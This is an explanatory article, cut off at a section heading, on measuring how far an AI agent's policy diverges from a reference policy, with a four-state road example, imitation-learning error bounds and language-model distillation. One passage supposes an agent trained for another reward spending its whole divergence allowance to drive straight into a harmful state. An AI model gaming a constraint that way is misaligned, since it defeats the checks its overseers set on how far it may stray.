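# Which states to use when measuring how far an AI agent's policy diverges from a reference policy

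## What does it mean to measure divergence between two policies?

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, but it applies to anything that makes a series of decisions, such as a human driver, a robot controller or a language model writing a text piece by piece. Developers often want to know how far one policy has moved from another. For example, a company that trains a car to imitate human drivers wants to know how closely it does so, and a laboratory that trains a language model further wants to know how much the new version differs from the old one, which it has already tested. Policy divergence is the general name for a number that measures this difference.

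The agent is the policy being tested, which is or will be deployed, and the reference is the policy it is compared with. The reference is called the expert in imitation learning, the old or base policy in reinforcement learning, and the teacher in distillation, where a small language model learns to copy a larger one.

Measuring divergence between two policies is difficult because a policy has a separate set of action probabilities for every situation. Two drivers may drive identically on a dry motorway and very differently on ice. The measured difference between them depends on how much of the sample is driving on ice, and the two policies don't determine what that proportion should be.

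### States, occupancy and value

A state is what the policy acts on at one step. For example, a small world might have four states: Road, Ditch, Pit and Vault. Every run starts on Road and lasts 1,000 steps (the horizon). Each step earns a reward of 1 on Road and 0 anywhere else. The reference policy stays on Road with probability 1. Its rule for Ditch is to return to Road at once, but it never enters Ditch.

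Occupancy is the share of time that a policy spends in each state when it runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses d_t for the distribution of states at step t when the policy has chosen every earlier action, and d for the average of d_t over the run. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps, an agent leaves Road for Ditch with probability 0.001 at each step and never comes back. Then d_1 puts all its weight on Road, d_2 puts 0.999 there, and the last d_t puts 0.368 there. The average d puts 0.632 on Road and 0.368 on Ditch. State-action occupancy also counts the action taken. The agent is on Road and chooses to leave in about 0.0006 of all steps, and is in Ditch and chooses to stay in 0.368 of them.

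Value loss is the reference's expected total reward minus the agent's. The reference earns 1,000 and this agent earns about 632, so the loss is about 368. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write a policy's return as the average reward over its state-action occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same value, regardless of how they would act in states they never visit.

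### The difference at a single state

At any one state the comparison is between two lists of probabilities, and there are several standard ways to make it.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the lists. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. If the reference stays on Road with probability 1 and the agent with probability 0.999, the TV at Road is half of (0.001 + 0.001), which is 0.001. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that the random choices of two policies can be paired so that they differ only with probability equal to the TV. Under the best pairing, a TV of 0.001 means the two policies act differently on average once in a thousand visits to that state.

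Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and averages it over the choices of one policy. Forward KL averages over the reference's choices, and reverse KL over the agent's:

Forward KL = Σ reference(a) × log [reference(a) / agent(a)]

Reverse KL = Σ agent(a) × log [agent(a) / reference(a)]

Suppose that at a fork the reference turns left or right with equal probability, and the agent turns left with probability 0.99. The TV is 0.49. Forward KL is 1.61 (with natural logarithms), because the agent rarely turns right, which the reference does half the time. Reverse KL is only 0.64, because the agent nearly always turns left, which the reference also does often. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the effect on training by fitting a single bell curve to a reference distribution with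 two separate peaks. Forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks and puts weight on the empty region between them, while reverse KL produces a narrow curve on one peak.

KL has no upper limit, which matters when a policy is nearly deterministic. If the agent ever takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero, reverse KL is infinite. This happens on Road even at a departure rate of one in a thousand. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a small grid world, where KL was infinite both for two routes that a person would call nearly identical and for two that a person would call quite different. The worked example below uses TV for this reason.

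By Pinsker's inequality, TV is never more than the square root of half the KL. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) extends this to averages over states, showing that the average TV is at most the square root of half the average KL. A small average KL therefore guarantees a small average TV over the same states, but not over a different set of states. A small TV does not guarantee a small KL, which can be infinite even when the TV is 0.001.

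### Choosing the states

To turn differences at single states into one figure for two policies, give each state s a weight w(s), with the weights adding up to 1, and take the average:

D_w = Σ w(s) × D(agent's actions at s, reference's actions at s)

Equivalently, one can draw states at random according to w, compare the policies at each, and average the results. D can be TV, KL in either direction, or some other distance between probability distributions. Fu and colleagues give this as the general form of earlier measures of how varied a collection of policies is, though they criticise those measures and propose one based on distances between states instead. Song and Zheng use nearly the same form for language models, with states drawn from an arbitrary "collection policy" and an optional extra weight on each state. Researchers who want a varied collection look for policies that are far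 apart, while those who train a student want it close to its teacher, but both formulas leave w open. The choice of D doesn't constrain w either, so whoever measures the divergence has to choose w. There are three main options.

One option is to weight states by the reference policy's occupancy, which gives reference-state divergence. To measure it, we take logs of the reference policy's behavior and check what the agent would have done at each logged state. The traditional approach to imitation learning, as Ross and colleagues describe it, trains a policy to match the expert on the states the expert visited. Schulman and colleagues similarly limit how far a policy may move in one round of reinforcement learning by capping the KL divergence averaged over states the old policy visited.

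Another option is to weight states by the agent's own occupancy, which gives own-state divergence. The evaluator runs the agent, records the states it visits, and checks what the reference policy would have done in each. Ross and colleagues propose this as the quantity an imitator should minimise. They also note that it is awkward to work with because changing the policy changes the states being averaged over, so the evaluator can only sample them by running the policy. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) makes the same contrast in terms of divergence. The trained policy's actions need to match the expert's on the states the trained policy visits, but ordinary imitation training reduces the mismatch only on the expert's states.

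The remaining option is to take the largest difference over a stated set of states. This worst-case divergence fits the same formula, with all the weight on the single state where the policies differ most. Schulman and colleagues use it to prove their main theorem, but their working algorithm uses the average over the old policy's states, because a limit at every state means an impractical number of constraints. They call the average a heuristic approximation and report that the two performed similarly in their experiments. Whether the choice of w is only a technical convenience depends on the agents, as the example below shows.

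The choice of states is independent of the choice between forward and reverse KL, though the two are easy to confuse because both depend on which policy does the sampling. The direction of the KL determines which policy picks the action at a given state, while the choice of states determines which policy picks the state. The limit that Schulman and colleagues set uses forward KL over the reference's states. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chat models on people's preferences, adds a penalty for straying from the starting model, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as a reverse KL over the trained model's own states. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) includes a method that uses forward KL over the student's own states. It treats the two choices as separate settings of one algorithm and allows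 a mixture of states, with a fraction λ of the texts coming from the student and the rest from a fixed data set.

### Four agents on one road

The road world is small enough for us to calculate every figure exactly. The horizon is 1,000, every run starts on Road, and the reference policy stays there. Each agent below copies the reference policy except where noted.

Agent A leaves Road for Ditch with probability 0.001 per step and never returns.

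Agent B leaves Road for Ditch with probability 0.1 per step and returns at the next step, as the reference would.

Agent C behaves exactly like the reference in Road, Ditch and Pit, but does the opposite in Vault, which no policy can reach.

At each step in Road, agent D moves to Pit with probability 0.001. No policy can return from Pit, and both D and the reference policy wait there.

Agent A's figures come from a short sum. It is still on Road at step t if it has failed to leave t − 1 times in a row, which has probability 0.999^(t−1). Adding these probabilities over 1,000 steps gives the expected number of steps on Road:

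(1 − 0.999^1000) / 0.001 = (1 − 0.368) / 0.001 = 632

The other 368 steps are in Ditch and earn nothing, so the value loss is 368. (The share of time in Ditch, 0.368, matches the chance of never leaving Road only because the horizon times the departure rate is exactly 1 in this example.) The TV between A and the reference is 0.001 on Road and 1 in Ditch, where A always stays and the reference always returns. The average TV, weighted by the time A spends in each state, is 0.632 × 0.001 + 0.368 × 1, or about 0.368.

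Agent B settles into spending ten steps on Road for every one in Ditch, so it is in Ditch about 9.1% of the time and loses 91. Its TV is 0.1 on Road and 0 in Ditch, where it acts as the reference would. Agent D divides its time as A does, with Pit in place of Ditch, and also loses 368. D and the reference behave identically in Pit, so they differ only on Road, where D spends 63.2% of its time and has a TV of 0.001.

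| Agent | Reference-state TV | Own-state TV | Worst-case TV | Value loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: leaves rarely, never returns | 0.001 | 0.368 | 1 | 368 |
| B: leaves often, returns at once | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 91 |
| C: differs only in Vault | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: leaves rarely, cannot return | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 368 |

Reference-state TV ranks A and B in the wrong order, putting B a hundred times further from the reference than A even though A loses four times as much reward. The reference's logs contain only Road, where A does imitate the reference more closely. The important difference between the agents is how they act in Ditch, which never appears in these logs, however many are collected. The next section covers how much a low reference-state TV can still guarantee about value loss.

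Own-state TV ranks A and B correctly, and multiplied by 1,000 it nearly equals their value losses. That match makes the measure look slightly better than it is. It occurs because, for these two agents, each unit of disagreement happens to reduce reward by about one unit: A loses 1 for every step on which it refuses to return, and B loses 1 for every departure. In general, the reduction could be larger or smaller.

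Worst-case TV gives C the maximum score of 1, the same as A, although C never does anything that the reference would not do. A developer who rejected every agent above some worst-case limit would therefore reject C, which is harmless. The remedy is to choose which states the maximum covers. Leaving out Vault lowers C's score to 0, but this requires knowing that Vault is unreachable. That is obvious in a world of four states but may be very hard to establish elsewhere.

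Agent D scores low on all three measures. Its score on the reference's states is the same as A's, its own-state TV is the smallest of any agent except C, and its worst-case TV is the smallest in the table. Yet it ties for the largest value loss. The whole loss comes from one action that D takes with probability 0.001. After that, D and the reference agree, because no action in Pit is better than waiting. No weighted average of action differences can detect this loss, since D never differs from the reference by more than 0.001 at any state. A comparison of occupancies would detect it, because D spends 37% of its time in Pit and the reference spends none there.

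A measure based on actions can also report a large divergence between policies that follow the same strategy. Fu and colleagues describe a simulated football team in which one player stands idle in the backfield while the others attack. If that player's actions become random, the measured divergence can be large even though the team's strategy is unchanged. Unlike C's odd behavior in Vault, the random actions occur in states that the team visits all the time, so changing w does not remove the divergence.

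The general formula makes plain how much freedom the weighting allows. For Agent A, with weight only on Road and Ditch,

D_w = 0.001 × w(Road) + 1 × w(Ditch)

The divergence is 0.001 with no weight on Ditch and 1 with all the weight there. Changing the weight can produce any value in between, even though both policies stay the same. An even mixture of the reference's states and A's own states, which Agarwal and colleagues' λ of one half would produce here, gives about 0.185. A reported divergence of 0.185 is therefore close to meaningless without the states used to measure it.

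Some weightings enter without anyone choosing them deliberately. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes each later step count for slightly less than the one before. Schulman and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both define occupancy with one. In the road world, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks A's own-state TV from 0.368 to 0.091 and leaves B's at 0.091, so the two agents become indistinguishable. A's trouble comes late in the run, and by then the discounted average has nearly stopped counting. (Discounted value losses would be equal too. If the later steps really do matter less, the tie is correct.)

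Others have tried to exclude irrelevant states based on which policies can reach them, but the exact condition matters. Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, requires a state to have a non-zero chance of occurring under both policies. This excludes Vault but, taken literally, also excludes Ditch for Agent A, because the reference never goes there, which brings back the misleading 0.001. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) instead runs both policies and ignores only the states that neither can reach, so it excludes Vault and keeps Ditch. It also requires the policies' different actions to lead to different next states, which filters out some disagreements that have no consequences.

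### The same quantities for a language model

These definitions apply directly to a language model, which writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. The policy is the list of next-token probabilities that the model already computes. Each state usually has between 32,000 and 128,000 possible actions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Rewards are normally not discounted, because a response is finite and its quality often becomes clear only at the end.

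A language model has too many states for anyone to search them all for the worst case. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a prompt has about 10^45 possible continuations of just ten tokens. Any maximum that a developer reports is therefore a maximum over some chosen set. For example, *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Schulman and colleagues' limit that applies separately at each state in a batch of sampled responses. The limit does not directly constrain the model on text outside the batch.

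States also never recur within a response. Agent B can go back to the same Road it left, but a model that writes a wrong line in a proof has that line in its context from then on. For a language model, returning means behaving sensibly in a state that still contains the mistake. A model that notices the error two lines later and corrects it resembles B, while one that builds on the error to the end resembles A. A model that deletes a file with no backup resembles D, since it and the reference would write the same apology afterward. Song and Zheng use the proof example to explain why the source of the states matters. After an incorrect step, the teacher's original solution no longer describes how to continue, so someone has to ask the teacher again from that point.

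In this setting, reference states are fixed texts. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) describes the older way of training a student model as drawing prefixes (the beginnings of responses) from reference answers or the teacher's own output, and points out that these lack the student's mistakes. Own states are prefixes that the student has written. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) gives the standard objective for training on them, which is the reverse KL between student and teacher at each token, summed over responses that the student generated. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all used this kind of training. An evaluator can also use these training formulas to measure the divergence between two finished models without updating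 either.

The evaluator must also choose the prompts, how to weight responses of different lengths, and which version of the agent to sample from, and each choice affects w. Even own-state divergence starts from prompts that somebody else selected, and divergence measured on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to divergence on medical questions. This choice is easy to miss in the road world because every run starts in the same place. Agarwal and colleagues average the divergence within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a ten-token answer counts ten times as much as a token in a hundred-token answer. Summing over tokens instead, as in the standard objective above, gives every token the same weight, so long answers dominate the total. The agent's own states also change as it is trained. Song and Zheng warn that responses from an earlier version become outdated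 once training continues, and that rescoring them with the teacher does not fix this.

Computing D at a single state also takes more work than in the road example. The exact KL is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* calls computationally expensive to compute at every position in training. A common shortcut uses only the token the agent wrote and takes the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. Averaged over many samples, this gives the reverse KL, but individual values are noisy. At the fork described earlier, 99 samples in 100 would give 0.68 and the remaining one would give −3.91, for an average of 0.64. The shortcut does not give the forward KL, which requires samples from the reference or its full list of probabilities.

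The two models must also face the same decision. Song and Zheng allow for a teacher that sees text the student doesn't, such as a worked solution. The divergence then reflects the extra information as well as any difference in how the models behave, so in an evaluation it's usually better to give both models the same text.

When a model uses tools, the state has to include the tool results as well as the model's own text. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a program called a scaffold formats the prompts, passes on the tool calls, appends the results to the conversation and repeats until the task ends. The paper treats the model and scaffold together as one policy, so changing the scaffold changes the agent even when the model stays the same. In the paper's tests of scientific agents,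 however, the choice between two scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. Because tool results come from outside the model, an evaluator has to run or simulate the tools, as well as generate text, to produce this agent's own states.

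## What does agreement on the reference policy's states guarantee?

Agreement on the reference policy's states limits how much value an agent can lose, but the limit loosens quickly as runs get longer, and it depends on whether the evaluator counts disagreements by step or by run. On Road, agents A and D choose the reference's action 999 times in 1,000, yet each loses 368 of the 1,000 available reward.

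### Two ways to add up the same loss

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves the performance difference lemma, an exact link between disagreement and loss. The lemma uses action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy until the end of the run. That policy is the agent's for Q_agent and the reference policy for Q_reference.

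To derive the lemma for a run of H steps, suppose that the reference makes the first k decisions and then hands over to the agent. Call the expected total reward M(k). M(0) is the agent's reward and M(H) is the reference's, so the value loss is the sum of all the differences M(k) − M(k−1). In both M(k) and M(k−1), the reference makes the first k − 1 decisions, so the states at step k are the ones the reference visits. The agent makes every decision after step k in both. The only difference is who decides at step k, which gives

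Value loss = Σ over steps, averaged over the reference's states, of [Q_agent(s, reference's action) − Q_agent(s, agent's action)]

If the agent goes first and hands over to the reference, the same argument gives

Value loss = Σ over steps, averaged over the agent's states, of [Q_reference(s, reference's action) − Q_reference(s, agent's action)]

When a policy chooses at random, its term is an average over its choices. Both formulas are exact. Kakade and Langford's version covers endless runs with discounted rewards. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, a set of lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), gives the finite version over the agent's states.

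For Agent A, the two sums reach 368 in different ways. Over the reference's states, every step is on Road and the chance of disagreement is always 0.001, but the stake, meaning the reward that depends on the decision, is large. If A leaves at the first step, it gives up the 632 it would otherwise expect to collect, so that step contributes about 0.63. Later steps contribute less because less of the run remains, and the thousand contributions add up to 368. Over the agent's states, A disagrees about 368 times per run, once when it leaves and then each time it refuses to return. Each disagreement reduces the reward by only 1, because Q_reference is calculated as if the reference then takes over and drives straight back to Road.

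The reference's logs show how often the agent would have acted differently, but the first sum also includes the stakes, which the logs don't show because stakes depend on how the agent behaves after leaving the logged states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the general rule that if the agent's action values always lie between 0 and some maximum, the loss is at most that maximum times the expected number of disagreements in a reference run. The same argument works with the largest stake in place of the maximum. Agent B would disagree 100 times in a reference run, with a stake of at most 1 each time because it returns at once, so its loss is at most 100, close to the actual 91. Agent A would disagree once, with a stake of up to 632. An evaluator who knew these stakes would rank the two agents correctly using only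 the reference's states, but would have to know what each agent does in Ditch.

If the states come from one policy, the action values must come from the other. Kakade and Langford raised this as a problem for reinforcement learning. A learner usually looks for improvements in the states its current policy visits, but its shortfall from the best possible policy depends on the states the best policy visits. The learner may therefore find almost nothing to improve while still performing far worse than the best policy, a problem they call "measure mismatch".

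### The quadratic bound

Without any knowledge of the stakes, we have to assume the worst. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that an action affects only the steps after it. A disagreement at step k can then cost at most H − k. If the agent disagrees with probability ε at every step of a reference run, the loss is at most

ε × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = εH(H − 1)/2

Bagnell and colleagues derive the bound in this form. The quadratic growth goes back to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which explains it by compounding errors. An imitator's mistake changes which states it reaches next, and it may make more mistakes there. For Agent A, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499.5, and the actual loss is 368.

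The gap exists because the bound counts a possible departure at every step, although a run that has already left can't leave again. This overcounting matters less when departures are rare. If A left with probability 0.0001 instead, the bound would be 49.95 and the loss 48.3. Some agents' losses come arbitrarily close to the bound, so no formula that uses only ε and H can give a tighter one.

The factor of one half requires the disagreement to be ε at every step. A reported divergence is usually an average over steps, which is a weaker condition. Suppose that every run starts in a Driveway that leads onto Road, and that the reference spends one step in 1,000 in the Driveway. Another agent always turns from the Driveway into Ditch and stays there, but would copy the reference perfectly on Road. Its reference-state TV is 0.001, the same as A's, but it loses 999. The bound for an average is twice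 as large, εH(H − 1), and this agent's loss equals it. Ross and colleagues state the 2010 result in nearly this form, as a loss of at most H²ε.

They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. It makes a mistake with probability ε when it receives the correct previous output. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a two-symbol sequence in which an error makes every later output wrong until another error reverses it. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, the program averages one mistake when it is given the correct previous outputs and 284 when it uses its own.

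To guarantee a loss below 1% over 1,000 steps, the bound requires the agent to disagree at most about once in 50,000 decisions, even with the factor of one half. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is about once in 500,000. As disagreement becomes more frequent, the bound soon exceeds the total reward available and no longer guarantees anything. Agent B's bound, for example, is 49,950, fifty times the total reward.

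### Counting runs instead of steps

The same logs can support a stronger guarantee if the evaluator scores each run as a whole. Assume that the reference always takes the same action in a given state. For each logged run, ask whether the agent would have disagreed with it at least once, and let p be the probability that it would. Until the first disagreement, the agent and the reference take the same actions and so can meet the same states. With probability 1 − p their whole runs match and earn the same reward. Otherwise the agent loses at most R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. This gives

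Value loss ≤ R × p

Agent A agrees with the reference at all 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.368, so p is 0.632 and its loss is at most 632. That is weaker than the bound of 499.5, because it allows as much loss for a departure near the end of a run as for one at the start. The bound based on p is stronger when disagreements cluster in the same runs. Suppose that it snows on one run in 1,000, and that an agent disagrees with the reference at every step of a snowy run but never on other runs. Its average disagreement per step is 0.001, the same as A's, but p is also 0.001, so its loss is at most 1.

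| Agent | Average disagreement per step | Chance of any disagreement in a run (p) | Whole-run bound | Quadratic bound | Value loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: leaves rarely, never returns | 0.001 | 0.632 | 632 | 499.5 | 368 |
| B: leaves often, returns at once | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 91 |
| C: differs only in Vault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: leaves rarely, cannot return | 0.001 | 0.632 | 632 | 499.5 | 368 |
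| Snow agent | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 499.5 | at most 1 |

Whole-run scoring also shows a problem with agent D, which looked almost harmless on all three earlier measures. Its one-in-1,000 chance of leaving at each decision becomes a 63% chance per run, which is far from close agreement. The score still puts B above A and D because it measures only whether an agent leaves, not what happens afterward.

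The strongest defence of reference-state measurement, a 2024 analysis by Foster, Block and Misra, builds on scores of this kind. As Simchowitz and colleagues summarise it, a longer horizon may not hurt an imitator at all if it is trained with the right loss function. That function is log loss, which is already used to train language models. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the reference's action. Adding it up over a run gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent would have matched the entire run. Minimising log loss therefore maximises the probability of the reference's whole runs, even though the computer processes them one step at a time.

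The analysis measures the gap between the two policies with the Hellinger distance between their distributions of whole runs. One common definition of its square is

h = 1 − Σ over possible runs of √(reference's probability × agent's probability)

The value of h is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The reference on Road has only one possible run, to which A gives probability 0.368, so h is 1 − √0.368, or about 0.39. When the reference is deterministic, p is never more than 2h, so h is a usable substitute for p. Log loss gives a direct way to control h.

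Suppose that training chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the reference itself, using n independent reference runs. A candidate at squared distance h from the reference has a chance of at most (1 − h)^n of matching or beating the reference's own log loss on those runs. Bad candidates therefore drop out quickly as n grows. With 95% probability, the candidate with the lowest log loss has

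h ≤ log(20N) / n

With a million candidates and 10,000 runs, h is at most 0.0017, p is at most 0.0034, and the agent loses at most 0.34% of the largest possible total reward. These bounds don't depend on the number of steps in a run.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. An agent with a fixed error rate per step, such as A, gets worse as runs get longer. But training on longer runs also gives more chances to detect each bad candidate. After 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps, a candidate like A would have differed from the logs thousands of times, and the reference policy would have a far lower log loss.

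Among other conditions, the result requires the candidates to include the reference policy or something very close to it. A small student model may be unable to represent its teacher, and a robot may lack information that the human demonstrator used. In these cases, more data can't remove the remaining disagreement, which may recur at every step.

The policy must also use the same parameters throughout the run. If training instead chose a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps from a million options, there would be a million to the power of 1,000 candidates. The limit on h would be about 1.4, which is useless because h can never exceed 1. The limit depends on the horizon again because the number of candidates grows with the number of steps. A neural network that applies one set of weights at every step avoids this problem.

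"Horizon-independent" also refers to the loss as a share of R. If a task gives a reward of 1 only for success at the end, R is 1 and the permitted loss doesn't grow with the number of steps. If it gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the permitted loss grows linearly, which is still much slower than quadratic growth.

The guarantee is weaker still if the reference policy chooses its actions at random. Two identical random policies will often choose different actions, so p no longer works as a score, and the proof has to compare the distributions of runs instead. The loss is then at most R × √(2h), which raises the limit in the example above from 0.34% of R to 5.8%. This weaker guarantee is the one that applies to most language models, because they sample their output.

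Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and with an Atari game. Imitators trained with log loss did not perform worse as the runs became longer. This is evidence that quadratic growth is a worst case and not typical, at least when the expert is another trained policy that a similar network can represent.

### Agents trained towards another goal

Evaluators often want to compare the reference with an agent that wasn't trained to imitate it, such as a model improved at some task by further reinforcement learning. The bound R × p still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its policy. If p is 0 and the reference is deterministic, the agent will behave exactly like the reference as long as runs start in the same way and the environment works as before.

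A test of p also requires no assumption about training. If a finished agent agrees with the reference policy at every step of 3,000 fresh reference runs, p is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence, so the loss is at most 0.1% of R. Agent A would fail this test almost immediately, because about two runs in three would contain a disagreement.

The argument that p will be small no longer applies. This agent was not selected by log loss, so more reference runs don't push it towards the reference. Its training gives it reasons to act differently, and one different action per run is enough for p to reach 1. The bound is then R, which holds without any measurement. An agent that found a faster route and one that drove into Pit would both have a p of 1.

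Trained agents can also come much closer to the worst case than imitators do. An imitator's mistakes come from limited data or limited capacity, and many of them will happen where little is at stake. Suppose that training rewards an agent for time in Pit but limits its average reference-state TV to 0.001. Over a run of 1,000 steps, this allows a total departure probability of 1. If the agent can recognise the first step of a run, its best plan is to use the whole allowance there by going straight to Pit. It then loses 999, while D, with the same average disagreement, loses 368.

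Kakade and Langford avoid this problem by restricting how the new policy is built. At every state, it follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and a proposed improvement with probability α. They prove that performance changes by an amount proportional to α, which the learner can estimate on the old policy's states, minus a penalty proportional to α² when α is small. The penalty accounts for states that the new policy reaches only because it has already acted differently from the old one.

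The road world shows how much the restriction helps. Suppose the old policy is the reference and the proposed change is a policy that always drives into Ditch and stays there. With α = 0.001, the mixture leaves Road with probability 0.001, just as A does, so its reference-state TV is identical to A's. In Ditch, however, the mixture returns to Road with probability 0.999, so its total loss is only about 1. The guarantee comes from knowing that the mixture copies the reference in almost every decision in every state, including Ditch, which could not have been learned from the logs.

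### When actions are continuous

Everything so far assumes that the agent can take exactly the same action as the reference. This is reasonable for a language model, which picks from a list of tokens, but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. If the expert steers at 10 degrees and the agent at 10.001, a person would call that excellent agreement, but the TV between the two deterministic policies is 1 because the actions differ. An imitator may keep getting closer to the expert without ever matching it exactly, in which case p stays at 1.

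Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which the learner must estimate a smooth function from n exact samples. The learner's typical error can shrink as fast as 1/n, but the expected share of points where its estimate is not exactly right is still 100%. They argue that both the older quadratic bound and the analysis by Foster and colleagues require a kind of exact agreement that a learner can't achieve in deterministic continuous control.

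A natural alternative is to measure the distance between the two policies' actions. If changing an action changes the agent's action value by at most L times the size of the change, the performance difference lemma still gives a bound: the loss is at most L times the total distance between the actions over a reference run. But L depends on how the agent responds to its own deviations. If the agent shrinks each deviation by a tenth per step, a new error of 0.001 at every step never produces a total deviation above 0.01. If it enlarges each deviation by 5% per step, the same errors produce a total deviation of 2.6 after 100 steps.

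An agent that imitates an expert may enlarge deviations even in a system that looks very safe. The paper considers strongly stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, both when the expert is in control and when a fixed sequence of actions plays out regardless of what happens. The expert and the system are also smooth and deterministic, so conditions should strongly favour an imitator.

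The difficulty is that the imitator doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. A simplified version has two cars, where x is the car's distance from the centre of its lane and u is the steering action:

Car 1: next x = 0.5x + u, and its expert chooses u = −0.6x

Car 2: next x = 0.5x − u, and its expert chooses u = 0.6x

The second car has its steering wired backwards. Each expert steers its own car correctly, reducing any deviation from the centre of the lane to a tenth of its size, on the opposite side. If the experts swap cars, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 73 steps. If every demonstration stays exactly in the centre, the deviation is always 0 and both experts always choose a steering action of 0, so nobody can tell from the logs which car the agent will drive.

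In this simplified version, the imitator could stay stable by never steering, since each car halves its deviation by itself. The paper's full construction adds dimensions in which the expert has to act, so an imitator that does nothing fails to copy the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if an imitator from a broad class of simple policies copies the expert well, its errors grow in at least one system that fits the data.

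In their main theorem, a learner with enough demonstrations can reduce its error on the expert's states to roughly some small value ε. But for any learner that produces a simple policy, there is a system in the family where the policy's expected reward in use falls short of the expert's by at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The result applies to every training method that uses only the expert's data, including methods that are given the reward.

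This is a worst-case result about specially constructed systems, so it doesn't imply that real robots usually fail this way. The Walker2d experiments, which also involve continuous actions, suggest that many don't. But the result does show that, with continuous actions, even a tiny average error on the expert's states doesn't guarantee any limit on the loss unless the evaluator knows something more.

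The paper shows that if the agent itself keeps the system stable, the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run. An engineer with a good model of the system could check directly whether the agent keeps it stable. If the system can be unstable when nobody corrects it, as with a balancing robot, the paper proves that exponential growth in the loss is unavoidable in the worst case for any learner restricted to the expert's runs, no matter how complex its policy.

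More complex policies can avoid the lower bound for stable systems. In simulations on one of the paper's hard examples, an ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error accumulated large deviations. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as action chunking, helped further, because the system's stability can dampen errors while the agent isn't reacting to them. Applying no control or random control produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but eventually produced smaller errors than all of them because the errors didn't accumulate.

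Better demonstrations can also solve the problem. Even ordinary imitation avoids severely compounding errors if the expert's runs spread out enough around its usual path and the expert reliably corrects its deviations. In the two-car example, a single demonstration that started slightly off centre would show which way the expert steers.

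## How does an agent reach states that the measurement never sampled?

If an agent starts where the reference starts, and the environment works the same way for both, the agent can only reach a state the reference never visits by first acting differently in a state they both visit. Agent A, for example, ends up in Ditch because of what it does on Road. So in principle, the reference's logs should always include a state where the two policies differ, but there are several ways to miss the difference in practice.

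### The exit-state argument

The argument depends on three conditions. The agent and the reference must draw their starting states from the same distribution. The environment must respond the same way to a given action in a given state, whichever policy chose the action. And the recorded state must contain everything that either policy uses to choose an action.

Suppose all this holds and the two policies have exactly the same action probabilities at every state the reference can visit. They face the same starting states and choose the same actions equally often, so they reach the same states equally often at step 2. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so every possible run has the same probability under both policies. Agent C's odd rule for Vault makes no difference because C never reaches Vault.

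If the conditions hold, an agent whose runs differ from the reference's must therefore have an exit state, which is a state that the reference visits and where the agent first acts differently. Road is the exit state for A, B and D. If the agent reaches a state that the reference could never reach, it must have taken an action at the exit state that has probability zero under the reference, since otherwise the reference would sometimes end up there too. The TV at the exit state is then at least the agent's probability of taking that action.

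This is a strong argument for measuring at the reference's states, but it requires the two policies to agree exactly at all of them. A real measurement is usually an average over a finite log, and an agent with a small average divergence can still leave the states the reference visits. The log may also miss states that the reference occasionally visits, so the unsampled states include more than those the reference never visits.

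### Why the exit goes unnoticed

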